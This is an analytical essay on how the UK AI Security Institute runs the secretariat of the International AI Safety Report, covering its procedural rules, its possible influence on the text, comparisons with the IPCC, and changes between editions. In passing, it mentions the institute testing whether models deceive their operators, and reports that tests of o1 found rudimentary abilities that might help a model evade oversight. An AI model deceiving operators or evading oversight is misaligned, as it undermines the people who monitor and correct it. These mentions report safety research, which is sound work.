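# The UK AI Security Institute as Secretariat of the International AI Safety Report

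## The report, the institute and the job of a secretariat

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage them. The UK government commissioned it in November 2023, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start. The report is meant for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to advise on it.

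The Chair appoints a group of researchers to write the report. A secretariat recruits those researchers, convenes meetings, collects comments, coordinates edits and publishes the report. Most of the secretariat's staff work for a British government body, the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025). The institute also tests AI models and researches their risks. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether a British agency has shaped what other governments read about the most advanced AI.

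### What the countries agreed at Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, proposed the report on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that countries lacked the shared understanding of the risks that they needed to deal with them together. They would also have to keep that understanding up to date because AI was developing so fast. He modelled the report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose first assessment, in 1990, gave governments a common scientific basis for negotiating a climate treaty. Under his proposal, an expert panel nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit would publish a "State of AI Science" report.

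On 2 November the European Union and the 29 countries at the summit, including China and the United States, agreed to support the idea. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a short statement by the summit's chair, sets out the terms. The report was to be "international, independent and inclusive". It would summarise existing research on frontier AI, the most capable AI at a given time, and identify priorities for further research. It would include no new research and make no recommendations on policy or regulation. Representatives of the participating countries would sit on an Expert Advisory Panel. The report was due before the next summit, which South Korea was to host about six months later.

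The UK alone made two practical decisions recorded in the statement: as host of the summit, it had commissioned Bengio as Chair, and it would "stand up the Secretariat to support the Chair and Expert Panel". The statement contains no other reason for putting the secretariat in London and no end date for the arrangement.

The British government's choice of Bengio as chair is easy to explain. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, and he sat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a research team inside the UK's technology department, had also named him to its advisory board, alongside the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser. Two months later the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which kept the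 board and would house Bengio's secretariat.

That is evidence of closeness but not of control. Bengio had a university post in Montreal and strong public views of his own. Murad Hemmadi reported for the Canadian outlet The Logic in *Montreal's Bengio to lead international effort to study frontier AI* (2023) that Bengio had repeatedly warned that AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that his fellow prizewinner Yann LeCun disputed this. Bengio's views make the institute's influence harder to establish, because if an edition dwells on severe risks, his own convictions may explain it just as well as anything the secretariat did.

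Bengio saw a different danger, pressure from governments outside the process. Oil-producing countries and companies had reportedly lobbied to water down the IPCC's conclusions, and the day after the summit he told Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*, that he feared similar pressure on his own work. He thought the six-month deadline might limit it. Outside pressure tends to anger the people who witness it, while a host government's influence, if there is any, would be harder to notice.

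### The institute

The government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the same day it announced the report's Chair. Most of the institute's work is unrelated to the report. Its staff test advanced AI models, before and after release, and research the risks. Under the early plans, they would test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, whether it might cause wider social harm, how easily users could break its safeguards, and whether it showed abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving its operators. The institute is not a regulator. It does not certify models as safe, has no say over their release, and needs AI companies to cooperate to get access to them.

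The institute has no power to compel anyone, so it has to work through evidence, and ministers openly hoped that this evidence would have influence abroad. In the founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they wrote that by building a body of evidence on risk the institute would "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". They also hoped it would help to "forge scientific consensus" about the state of AI. The government's press release for the launch, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, also presented the institute as a way of deepening Britain's "stake and influence" in the technology.

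Under the founding document, the institute would also house the report's secretariat, and the government expected the institute's research to inform the text. The plan, which was open from the start, was for one organisation to help run the review and supply some of the studies under review. This does not prove that the institute influenced the report, but it is a reason to ask whether it did.

The institute has since changed its name and its place in government. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when ministers broke up that department. They announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

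### What a secretariat does

In an international scientific assessment, experts who usually have other jobs review the literature on a subject and summarise it for governments. Reviewers in dozens of countries send comments that may contradict one another, and someone has to settle the wording before a deadline that diplomats often set. A secretariat coordinates this work and keeps it on schedule.

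The IPCC is the usual comparison, but its secretariat has a narrower job. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes an office of 15 people in Geneva that organises the twice-yearly meetings of member governments, manages the money, arranges travel for delegates from poorer countries and publicises the results. The IPCC also lists archiving and help with its conflict-of-interest policy among the office's duties. The office is small because it has no direct part in producing the assessments. That work falls to separate technical support units of five to ten people, each attached to the scientists who lead one of the IPCC's three working groups. When the head of the Geneva office asked for two scientific officers, a task group refused because it thought her staff should look after the quality of the process and leave the substance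 to others.

The AI report's secretariat does work that the IPCC splits between two bodies. It convenes the government nominees, as the IPCC's Geneva office does, and also helps to recruit writers and coordinates edits to drafts, which a technical support unit does in the IPCC. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff from the institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research centre founded by Bengio, who chairs the report.

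Scholars of international organisations, mostly in environmental politics, have studied for some time how work like this can bring influence. *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (2009), a chapter in a volume edited by Frank Biermann and Bernd Siebenhüner, separates cognitive, normative and executive influence. Roughly, officials can affect what people know and believe, how they negotiate with one another, and what they can carry out. Cognitive influence matters most for a report that only summarises evidence. It can be considerable even where officials have no vote. For example, researchers on the same project concluded that the staff of the UN convention on desertification had helped keep the concept of desertification alive.

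A secretariat can influence a report through routine administrative work, without acting in bad faith or writing any of the text. If nine reviewers object to a paragraph, the official who collates their comments can pass them on as nine separate quibbles or as one serious objection, and a busy Chair may well react differently. If the secretariat draws up the first list of possible writers, people who are not on it start at a disadvantage. If it sets a short review period, it favours governments with large technical staffs. And when the secretariat shares an employer with a research team, writers who want the latest test results know they can ask that team.

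The secretariat also has reasons not to steer the report. The report is useful to Britain only while other governments trust it, and officials caught steering the text would put that trust at risk. Panel members see the drafts, and the Chair has the final say on the wording and a reputation to protect. A cautious secretariat might well decide that it serves its own government best by staying out of the argument altogether.

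The host can also gain credit without influencing the content. In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) listed the interim report as one of its own "products", alongside Inspect, its software for testing models. The institute's web page for the report, AISI's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, describes it as "coordinated by AISI". The official page for the next edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), describes the secretariat's role as "operational support" and states that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". Neither description is strong evidence of how much the institute contributed, because an agency listing its achievements has a reason to make its part sound large, while a government vouching for a report's independence has a reason to make that part sound small.

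### Power, opportunity and documented effect

Arguments about the institute's role tend to mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the rules give the secretariat a power. The second is that the secretariat had an opportunity to influence the report, whatever the rules allow. The third is that the secretariat had a documented effect on the text or on what governments did with the report.

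In a hypothetical case, the first report needs someone to write about cyberattacks. An official in the secretariat suggests a researcher at a British university, and Bengio appoints her.

Under the rules for the report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the secretariat should advise the Chair on who joins the writing group. The Chair decides, so the official could not appoint anyone.

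The opportunity is also real. The official could have picked a researcher whose reading of the evidence matched the institute's, or simply the most cited person in the field. The opportunity is the same in both cases, so it is little evidence of which choice the official made. It can also exist without a formal rule, since a remark over coffee might influence the choice as much as a formal shortlist.

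Documenting an effect requires much more. There would have to be a record that the secretariat proposed the researcher, and reason to think that Bengio would not have chosen her anyway, which is doubtful if she is well known. Her section would also have to differ from what another competent writer would have produced. To show an effect on governments, one would then need to find officials who relied on that section and would have acted differently without it. Shortlists, successive drafts, logs of comments and testimony from people who were present could supply some of this evidence. The rules require the government to publish the writers' names, but not the list of candidates or who proposed them, so the public cannot see how she was chosen.

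A critic who points to the official's suggestion has shown only that the official had an opportunity to influence the report. Defenders can reply that the Chair has the final decision, which limits the official's power but does not show that the suggestion made no difference. When the records are private, outsiders often cannot tell whether a suggestion had no effect or had one they cannot trace.

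### Editions and names

The report has changed its name along the way, as has its host. The "State of the Science" report became the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety in February 2024, as the UK government announced in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, and took its present title with the first full edition. The main dates are:

- 17 May 2024: interim report, for the summit in Seoul
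- 29 January 2025: first full report (the 2025 report), for the summit in Paris
- February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute
- 15 October 2025: First Key Update, a short supplement between annual editions
- 25 November 2025: Second Key Update
- February 2026: second full report (the 2026 report), for the summit in New Delhi

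## The 2024 rules and what they let the secretariat do

The UK government published the rules for the report on 1 February 2024 as "principles and procedures", in 33 short numbered paragraphs. The first 11 set aims and standards, such as citing only high-quality sources and presenting disagreements between experts objectively. The rest cover the timetable, who decides what, and how to handle disputes.

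Accounts differ on who made these rules. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK had set the procedures unilaterally. They were not hostile to the report, which they praised, and two of them later joined the writing group for the 2026 edition. The UK government's page for the 2025 report described the same procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both accounts may be true. Ministers released the rules on the day they announced the panel, and the AI Security Institute's *Third progress report*, from early 2024, lists publishing them as one of the institute's achievements. Most likely British officials drafted the text, including how much power the panel would have, and the panel then agreed to it.

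### The Chair's decisions and the secretariat's duties

Under paragraph 17, the Chair has the final say on the report's scope, who writes it, and its content, down to the wording. He also appoints the senior advisers and chairs the panel's meetings. No government has a veto, including the British government, which has one nominee on the panel like any other.

The secretariat makes no decisions about the text. Paragraphs 13 and 26 to 30 set out its own duties, and under paragraph 31 it and the Chair are jointly responsible for seeking consensus within the panel. Some of these duties bring its staff much closer to the substance than others do.

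The secretariat's advice on whom to appoint as writers could affect how the first draft interprets disputed research. This matters because reviewers usually amend a draft rather than replace it. The checks on this influence are fairly good. The Chair has to draw on a range of backgrounds, and the names are public, so outsiders would notice a lopsided group. The list in the 2026 report does not look lopsided. It includes Sayash Kapoor among the writers and Arvind Narayanan among the senior advisers, two Princeton computer scientists well known for doubting forecasts of AI catastrophe.

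The secretariat also forms and convenes the panel. Governments choose their own nominees, so staff cannot fill it with people they favour. Staff can affect how well the panel works through the notice they give members before a meeting, the papers they send, and how persistently they follow up with governments that have not nominated anyone. In July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still listed Australia as "awaiting nomination". The Chair must hold at least two panel meetings per report, which guarantees the panel some involvement, but not much.

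After the panel has read a draft, the secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. This duty gives it more influence over the text than any other, because staff can make an objection look major or minor. The main check on this influence is that panel members see a near-final version and can find out how their comments were handled.

Paragraph 29 is the broadest. The secretariat should meet the Chair regularly and advise him "in all their duties". His duties include scope, writers and wording, so staff may properly offer an opinion on any of these, though he is free to ignore it. Nobody has to record the advice, and the secretariat sees him regularly, while the panel can count on only two meetings. A Chair with other advisers is harder to steer, and Bengio appointed two from outside the institute to help plan the 2026 report: Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think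 tank, and Sören Mindermann of Mila.

Under paragraph 30, the secretariat advises on making the report suitable for a policy audience. Most of this may be plain-English editing, but to make a long technical document usable for a minister, someone also has to choose which findings go into the summary and how many caveats to keep. For example, a chapter might conclude that AI helped novices in laboratory tests, that there were few tests, and that nobody knows whether the help would carry over to real life. A summary with only the first of these points would be shorter and easier to read, but it would leave a different impression. The writers and the panel can object to such a cut, and the Chair can reverse it. Paragraph 11, which rules out policy recommendations, is a weaker safeguard because a summary can be slanted without recommending anything.

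Staff must also deliver the report "to a high quality and on time". The deadline gives them some leverage, since they can tell a writer there is no time for more changes. But the timetable has been flexible. The second version was due in the last quarter of 2024 and came out at the end of January 2025.

Paragraph 13 requires the secretariat to explore options for reports after 2024, which could affect whether there would be more reports, how often, and who would run them. This put the staff in the awkward position of advising on their own replacement. The other participating governments were the check on this, because Britain needed their agreement to keep hosting the secretariat.

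### A disputed sentence, from comment to footnote

A hypothetical case shows how the duties fit together. A draft says, "Many experts think that AI systems could escape human control within ten years." A panel member wants to change "many" to "some" because, she says, "many" rests on a single survey that most recipients didn't answer.

Her comment arrives with several hundred others, and an official in the secretariat has to sort them. If he files hers under evidence, the writer will probably go back to the survey, but if he files it under wording, the writer may only change "many" to "a number of". Two other members have complained that the sentence is too weak. The official could accurately report that members disagree about whether it is too strong or too weak. A tired writer might take that as permission to leave the sentence alone, and her point about the survey's response rate would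 be lost even though nobody had suppressed it.

The member asks what happened to her comment. Because the secretariat has to help the panel reach consensus, the official calls her and suggests the wording "many of the experts who answered one survey". She refuses because she thinks this is still misleading. At the next meeting, she puts her argument to the Chair in front of the other members. Being able to argue in person is the best protection in the procedure because it doesn't depend on anyone else's summary of her view. The Chair hears her out and makes the final decision under paragraph 32. He keeps "many" and adds a reference to the survey.

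The panel then receives the near-final version. Paragraph 33 entitles a member who still disagrees to have her view noted in a footnote or an appendix, and she chooses a footnote. The published report therefore has "many" in the text and a footnote giving one nominee's opinion that the evidence supports only "some". The rules don't specify who writes such a footnote, how long it may be, or whether it also appears in the executive summary, where many officials will stop reading.

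The secretariat had the most leverage in this case before the member found out what had happened to her comment, and very little once she took the matter to the Chair. Most commenters do not follow up, though, and the collation may well decide what happens to their comments.

At least one panel member has used the right to dissent. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative recorded a concern in the interim report that its general tone was "excessively negative". Neither the Chair nor the secretariat kept this unwelcome opinion out of the report, but the Chair was not obliged to change the tone in response.

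### How the IPCC divides the same work

When the UK government announced the rules, it described them as "inspired by best practice" at bodies such as the IPCC. It left out the IPCC's most distinctive feature, government approval of the result. Each IPCC assessment comes with a summary for policymakers, which representatives of the 195 member governments must approve line by line.

| | AI report, under the 2024 rules | IPCC |
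|---|---|---|
| Rules of procedure | Published by the UK, which describes them as agreed by the Chair and panel | Set by an assembly of member governments |
| Scope | The Chair decides | Governments approve the outline |
| Writers | The Chair appoints, with advice from the secretariat | Governments nominate; the scientists who lead each working group select |
| Final wording | The Chair decides | Governments approve the summary line by line |
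| Support staff | Provided by the UK | Three units, each funded by the government of a working group's co-chair |

In climate science, it is normal for a host country to pay for staff who work close to the text. Hughes (2024), in *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority*, used interviews and observation to describe the technical support units that do most of the IPCC's editorial administration. Each working group has two or more co-chairs, and the government of the co-chair from a developed country funds the group's unit, usually at that co-chair's own institution. Britain and the United States have each hosted a unit in five of the six assessment rounds since 1990, so British officials were copying an arrangement they knew. But the IPCC normally spreads its three units over three countries in each round, while the AI report has one secretariat.

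The AI report gives its Chair far more discretion than the IPCC gives anyone. It also gives its staff more influence in one respect, because no assembly of governments goes through the summary afterwards and reverses any changes made on their advice. But the IPCC's support staff can be more involved in the day-to-day writing. Hughes interviewed a member of one support unit who scheduled the work, ran meetings, supported the chair, co-wrote the technical summary and was "making sure the science is ok". The 2024 rules give the AI report's secretariat no drafting role of that kind.

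The IPCC also makes its Geneva office responsible for ensuring that the work programme follows the organisation's principles, according to its *Secretariat and Technical Support Units* page. Nobody has that task under the 2024 rules. A panel member who thought the secretariat had ignored the rules could complain to the Chair, but the secretariat is the Chair's own adviser.

Copying the IPCC would have had drawbacks for the AI report. An IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, but the first version of the AI report was due in about six months. Government approval can also distort the science. Pouget and colleagues mention the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of political compromise. A Chair with the final say can resist that pressure, but readers then have to trust him and, to some extent, the people who brief him.

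### Administration or influence

The official description of the secretariat's role has barely changed since 2025. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release from the Office of the Chair, repeats that the secretariat sits in the institute "to provide operational support". There is a decent case for taking this at face value. Bengio's final authority means a good deal if he is willing to be stubborn, because he knows the field better than the officials do and does not owe his career to them. Writers and panel members who feel badly treated can also go to him directly.

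"Operational support" describes arranging meetings better than it describes the staff's job in paragraphs 29 and 30, however, which is to advise. Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. According to his *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), the governments that set up the UN's own AI panel in 2025 wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help, and to give no advice on procedures or on the content of reports. The British rules invite such advice, which gives the secretariat more than an administrative role. That may have been simply common sense, given a part-time Chair and a very short deadline.

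Research on the IPCC suggests that administrators can matter even without such an invitation. *Actors, activities, and forms of authority in the IPCC* (Hughes, 2024) argues that scholars' interest in the relation between science and politics has led them to overlook the people who run the process. Support units introduce authors to the procedures, stay in touch with them throughout, and edit and harmonise their chapters. Nobody else has as much contact with the report while it is being written. The Geneva secretariat is permanent and formally at the centre of the organisation, yet it has lost authority as the support units have grown and it has moved further from the drafting. Closeness to the draft seems to matter more than formal position. If so, the AI report's secretariat is well placed to influence the report, since the panel's comments and the resulting edits pass through it, though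 this doesn't show that it changed a finding.

Studies of environmental treaties better show where to look for changes. Many build on *Managers of Global Change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner 2009), a collection of case studies of international bureaucracies. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) review the findings in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later volume. The secretariat of the UN biodiversity convention, for example, drafted decisions for the member governments. Governments usually amended or rewrote its drafts on contested issues, but often passed those on technical issues with only minor changes. Early documents can also have lasting influence. Nearly all the tools that the convention's members later used to manage overlaps with other treaties can be traced to one paper the secretariat wrote in 1995.

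If the AI report works in a similar way, the secretariat probably has more influence over definitions, chapter templates, early outlines and the unexciting parts of the summary than over the disputed claims about catastrophe, because the Chair and several governments are watching those claims closely.

Even there, proof would be difficult because, as Jörgens and colleagues note, international officials tend to keep their preferences to themselves or present them as someone else's. A secretariat's influence also can't be inferred from its mandate. One of the 2009 case studies found that the UN climate secretariat was in a "straitjacket" because governments fought over climate policy too fiercely to let it pursue an agenda. In the 2024 reassessment *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, Biermann accepts newer research finding that the same secretariat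 later freed itself from these constraints. After the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference failed and governments lost their collective leadership, they let the staff do more.

This research fits the AI report's secretariat poorly, because Biermann and Siebenhüner define an international bureaucracy as one beyond the direct control of any single government, and most of the secretariat's staff work for the British state. Treaty secretariats owe much of their freedom to answering to many governments, which cannot supervise them closely. Officials who work for one government have less room to pursue their own agenda, so the more relevant worry is that they might pursue that government's agenda.

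The secretariat's employer, the AI Security Institute, openly has an agenda. In October 2026, the institute described itself on its home page as working with other governments and AI developers "to shape global policymaking" on advanced AI. Treaty secretariats usually try to avoid appearing to have such an aim. It is a respectable aim for a national agency, and it may not affect the people who collate the panel's comments. But it means that their neutrality depends on their own professional habits and on the Chair, without the multilateral supervision that a treaty secretariat gets.

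Funding raises a similar doubt even about bodies that belong to many governments. Seventeen countries supply 95 percent of the IPCC's income, and Biermann asks what would happen if an assessment ran strongly against their interests. He does not answer the question, and the countries do not make their funding conditional on an assessment's findings.

The administrative and sceptical readings conflict less than they appear to. The Chair's final authority is a strong check on any claim that somebody disputes in front of him, but a weak one on the hundreds of small choices he never hears about, most of which are harmless.

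### Whether anyone updated the rules

Under paragraph 14, the rules should be reviewed and updated before any further report comes out, though it does not specify by whom. Paragraph 15 limits everything after it to the two versions of the first report, including the Chair's powers, the secretariat's duties in paragraphs 26 to 31, and the right to a footnote. The 2026 report should therefore have had new rules.

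If there are new rules, the government has not published them on the page where it published the old ones, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The page's update log has two entries, one for the original publication and one for a new list of panel members on 4 July 2025. The page mentions the upcoming second report and still presents the 2024 document as the account of how the process works. Officials may have reviewed the rules and left them unchanged, or the Chair and the secretariat may be working from an unpublished version.

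Practice has changed since 2024. The July 2025 list gives panel members the task of promoting the report's findings in their own countries, which was not in the 2024 rules. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues repeat paragraph 16 almost word for word in their disclaimer, so the Chair still has ultimate responsibility. But they also write that the writing team, under his leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content, whereas the 2024 rules gave the last word to the Chair alone. They say the panel gave "technical feedback only".

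Their account of the process covers who reviews the drafts and leaves it to the writers and the Chair to take up comments "where appropriate". It doesn't mention seeking consensus within the panel or a member's right to record a dissent. That right may have lapsed, in which case panel members have lost their only formal means of public protest. If it survives, a new member would have to learn of it from a document that limits its procedures to the first report. No published rules set out the secretariat's duties for the 2026 edition either.

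## The first report: interim version in May 2024, full version in January 2025

The Chair and the secretariat applied the 2024 rules twice in a year. The contributor lists in the interim and 2025 reports show how much the operation grew between the two.

| | Interim report | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 |
| Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 |
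| Experts, by the official count | 75 | 96 |
| Writers, including the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 (30 countries, the EU and the UN) | 33 (the OECD joined) |
| Outside organisations thanked for comments | 5, all based in the UK | 19 civil society reviewers and 14 companies, plus one organisation thanked separately |
| Secretariat | Unnamed UK officials and one person from Mila | Eight named staff from the institute and two from Mila |

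### The rush to Seoul

Bengio consulted the panel twice on the interim report, first about its scope and later on a full draft. The government had announced the panel on 1 February, so both rounds had to fit into about fifteen weeks. In a note at the end of the interim report, he conceded that a lack of time had forced some "difficult procedural decisions". He had kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest, and had taken comments from only a few civil society organisations.

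The secretariat's acknowledgements list the five organisations that commented. Four are British research institutes and think tanks, and the fifth is the AI Safety Institute, the only government AI agency listed. So some of the institute's staff were running the process while others commented on the text. Britain also had a seat on the panel, held by its chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean.

The most likely explanation is that officials were in a hurry and asked people they knew. The institute's comments may well have been useful, because it had more than 30 technical researchers by then and few governments had any. But nobody has published the comments, so outsiders cannot tell whether they changed the report.

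The best public evidence that a reviewer changed the interim report comes from Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, China's nominee on the panel. He said he was glad that his "major suggestions" had gone into the text. The UK government published his statement in *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight in first ever independent, international scientific report* (2024), its press release for the launch. Zeng did not explain what he had suggested, and the government, as host, had a strong reason to print the quote because it was keen to show that the process was international. Still, Zeng was better placed than most people to know whether his suggestions went in.

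### A wider second round

Bengio had more time for the full report, which covers evidence published before 5 December 2024, more than six months after the interim report came out. He also opened the process to the people he had previously excluded. The secretariat organised a review of drafts by companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI is not on the list of reviewers.

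All sixteen writers stayed on, and thirteen more joined them. The new senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who has warned about AI's dangers, and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects fairly modest economic gains from it. If the secretariat had any say in these appointments, it probably wasn't seeking a uniform group of experts.

The second list of reviewing organisations does not include the institute, but the secretariat's acknowledgements thank people from it, including Geoffrey Irving, whom the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) names as a research director, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had advised the technology secretary on AI policy. Britain's seat on the panel had meanwhile passed from McLean to Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute. The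 British government therefore had more ways than most governments to send comments to the writers.

Bengio's published plans explain quite a lot of how the report grew between the two versions, and the institute's interests do not explain it well. If the institute had used this access to push its own priorities, one might expect the sections on hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, which it tests for, to have grown most. All three did grow a good deal, with loss of control going from about three pages to ten, but the section on the environment went from two pages at most to eleven, which made it the longest in the chapter on risks. In his note of May 2024, Bengio had promised more on the environment and on the gap between countries that develop AI and those that do not. The 2025 report covers both, as well as copyright, privacy and bias, and this breadth is one of the main differences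 from the 2026 edition.

New evidence explains much of the remaining difference between the two versions. The interim report, in May 2024, found no strong evidence that existing systems could help people make biological weapons. By January 2025, the full report could cite experiments in which an AI system had sometimes written better plans for making them than experts with internet access. One leading company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from low to medium. The interim report also found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated hacking tasks. The full report said researchers had built systems that could find and exploit some vulnerabilities on their own.

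After the writers had stopped work, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, which did far better than earlier models in programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio, the Chair, responded in a two-page note under his own name, placed ahead of the key findings. He wrote that the results could have "profound implications" for AI risks, and that readers should bear them in mind when reading the report's risk assessments. The summary includes markers referring readers to the note. The note was probably the most prominent late change to the report.

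### How the writers handled disagreement

When experts disagreed, the writers usually described each position, gave the reasons for it and declined to pick a winner.

The interim report set out both sides of a disagreement about "scaling", which means training AI models with ever more data and computing power. Some researchers thought scaling had already brought real gains in understanding and reasoning. They expected that much more computing power, with perhaps a few moderate new ideas, could produce systems that matched people at most cognitive tasks. Sceptics replied that existing systems lacked causal reasoning, common sense and a flexible model of the world. They thought scaling alone would not supply these, and that the necessary breakthroughs might take many years. The report added that both sides could be partly right, since systems might reason worse than most people and still improve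 with each generation.

A minister who read this would understand what the argument was about, but not how many researchers were on each side or which side the writers found more convincing. The report frequently used phrases like "some experts", which can mean five people or half the field, though there was often no good survey to cite.

The passages on loss of control have the same weakness, and their wording changed between versions. Both versions describe some experts who consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI systems and others who consider it likely. The interim report also describes a third group, who see "low-likelihood risks" that deserve attention because they would be so severe. In the 2025 report, this group sees "a modest-likelihood risk" instead.

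"Modest" is a step up from "low", so it moves the middle position towards the worried end. The full version gives some grounds for more worry, such as tests of OpenAI's o1 model that found rudimentary versions of abilities that might help a system evade oversight. But neither version cites a survey for its adjective, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts had changed their minds or an editor had changed the description. A writer, a panel member, an official or Bengio could have proposed the new word. Edits like this one are a good place to start looking for influence on the report.

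Another edit made the text more cautious about policy. The interim report's conclusion argued that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into dealing with the risks. This came close to breaking the rule against policy recommendations, because whether to apply the precautionary principle is a political choice. The 2025 report's conclusion leaves out the principle and describes an urgent need to "work towards international agreement" instead. British ministers wanted international agreement, but so did Bengio and probably most of the people who would volunteer to write such a report, so the sentence is poor evidence of any one party's influence.

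### Ireland's objections and other criticism

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, was the only one of the 32 panel members to record a dissent in the interim report. He objected to its negative tone, fearing that the language might make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. He asked that future editions cover the effects of AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and the regulations that might limit the harm. He also saw a significant omission in the lack of attention to human rights assessments, which developers could carry out before building or releasing a system.

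The secretariat and the Chair printed his views on a separate page headed "Differing views", after the conclusion and the Chair's note. The executive summary does not mention his views, and neither does the government's press release, in which thirteen contributors besides Bengio praise the report.

Neither the Chair nor the secretariat published a reply, but the 2025 report looks like a partial answer. Near the front, it added that AI helps people and organisations to be more effective "most of the time, in most applications". One of the key findings now begins "AI does not happen to us" and warns that uncertainty about the future "can evoke fatalism", which is very close to what had worried Seoighe. He got less of what he wanted on regulation, since the chapter on managing risks still deals mainly with technical methods.

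The 2025 report has no page of differing views. Perhaps the longer process produced more agreement, or perhaps nobody thought a dissent near the back of a long document was worth writing. Seoighe sounded content in Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'*, an article on the launch, where he said the full report did acknowledge AI's potential benefits. He described his role as a conduit between the report and Irish AI experts, including Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, who is listed as a senior adviser to the second version but not the first.

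Other contributors were gentler. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, called the interim report "brave and insightful", but said she looked forward to Australia raising the voices of First Nations peoples in future editions. The reviewers of the full report included Old Ways New, an Australian consultancy that works with Indigenous knowledge.

Bengio, one of the tougher critics of the interim report, wrote in his note that the next version should draw on more research, weigh the evidence better and be more explicit about how convincing particular studies were. The last point matters most for a report of this kind, because a government can find studies itself but may have no one who can judge their quality.

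### A product with no government influence

The institute's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, wrote the *Fourth progress report* a few days after the interim report came out. He wrote that the institute had spent a year building up its staff, "and now we ship". He listed the interim report as "Product 3", after Inspect and the institute's tests of AI models, but credited Bengio as the report's Chair.

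Six months later, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, two of the institute's leaders, placed the report in a larger plan under the heading "Shaping global AI governance". Under this plan, the report would give governments a shared baseline for understanding AI safety. They could then agree on "red lines", meaning abilities that AI models should not have, and on how to respond when models approached them. The institute therefore had a use for the report in its own strategy, which gave it a reason to want the report to be good and widely trusted, and also some reason to care what the baseline was.

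The UK government's page for the 2025 report describes a much more detached arrangement, with "no industry or government influence". The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), used similar terms in his letter sending the report to the House of Commons science and technology committee, calling it an independent report that the UK had commissioned and supported through the secretariat.

Hogarth's description of the interim report does not strictly contradict the government's description of the full one, but the change of report alone does not explain the difference. The same institute housed the secretariat for both, and in both forewords Bengio thanked the British government for agreeing that the writers should have "complete independence".

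A better defence is that Hogarth meant only that his staff had helped to deliver the report, just as publishers call books their products without having written them. The institute could have delivered the report while the Chair and the writers decided its content, which is roughly the division of labour in the rules.

The claim of no influence is harder to defend, and would be hard to defend even if Hogarth had never mentioned products. On the same page, the government says that the review included input from industry, and that the Chair and writers considered all the feedback and "included it where needed". In the introduction to the 2025 report, the writers acknowledged that feedback from companies and policymakers, among others, had "strongly informed" the text. Many of the panel members who commented on drafts were government officials. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary at the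 time of the interim report, said in the press release that she had been clear when commissioning Bengio that the report had to reflect the importance of international cooperation.

The government can reasonably claim that no government or company controlled the content, and nothing on the public record contradicts this. But influence includes persuasion, and the review existed so that knowledgeable people could persuade the writers to improve the draft. The phrase "no influence" is therefore fairly accurate if it is read as "no control".

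The government's press release of 17 May 2024 on the interim report opens with research that shows what AI could do if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". Bengio's blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* uses the same phrase. Either Bengio borrowed it from officials or they borrowed it from him. In either case, the interim report does not study what would happen if collaboration failed, and it leaves out policy interventions. The publicity carried a message about cooperation that ministers wanted to send but that the report's evidence did not establish, and busy readers may well see only the press release.

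### Crown copyright, a series number, a mailbox and a foreword

When Pouget and colleagues assessed the project in August 2024, they called it the "UK-led report". Anyone who opened the document could see why.

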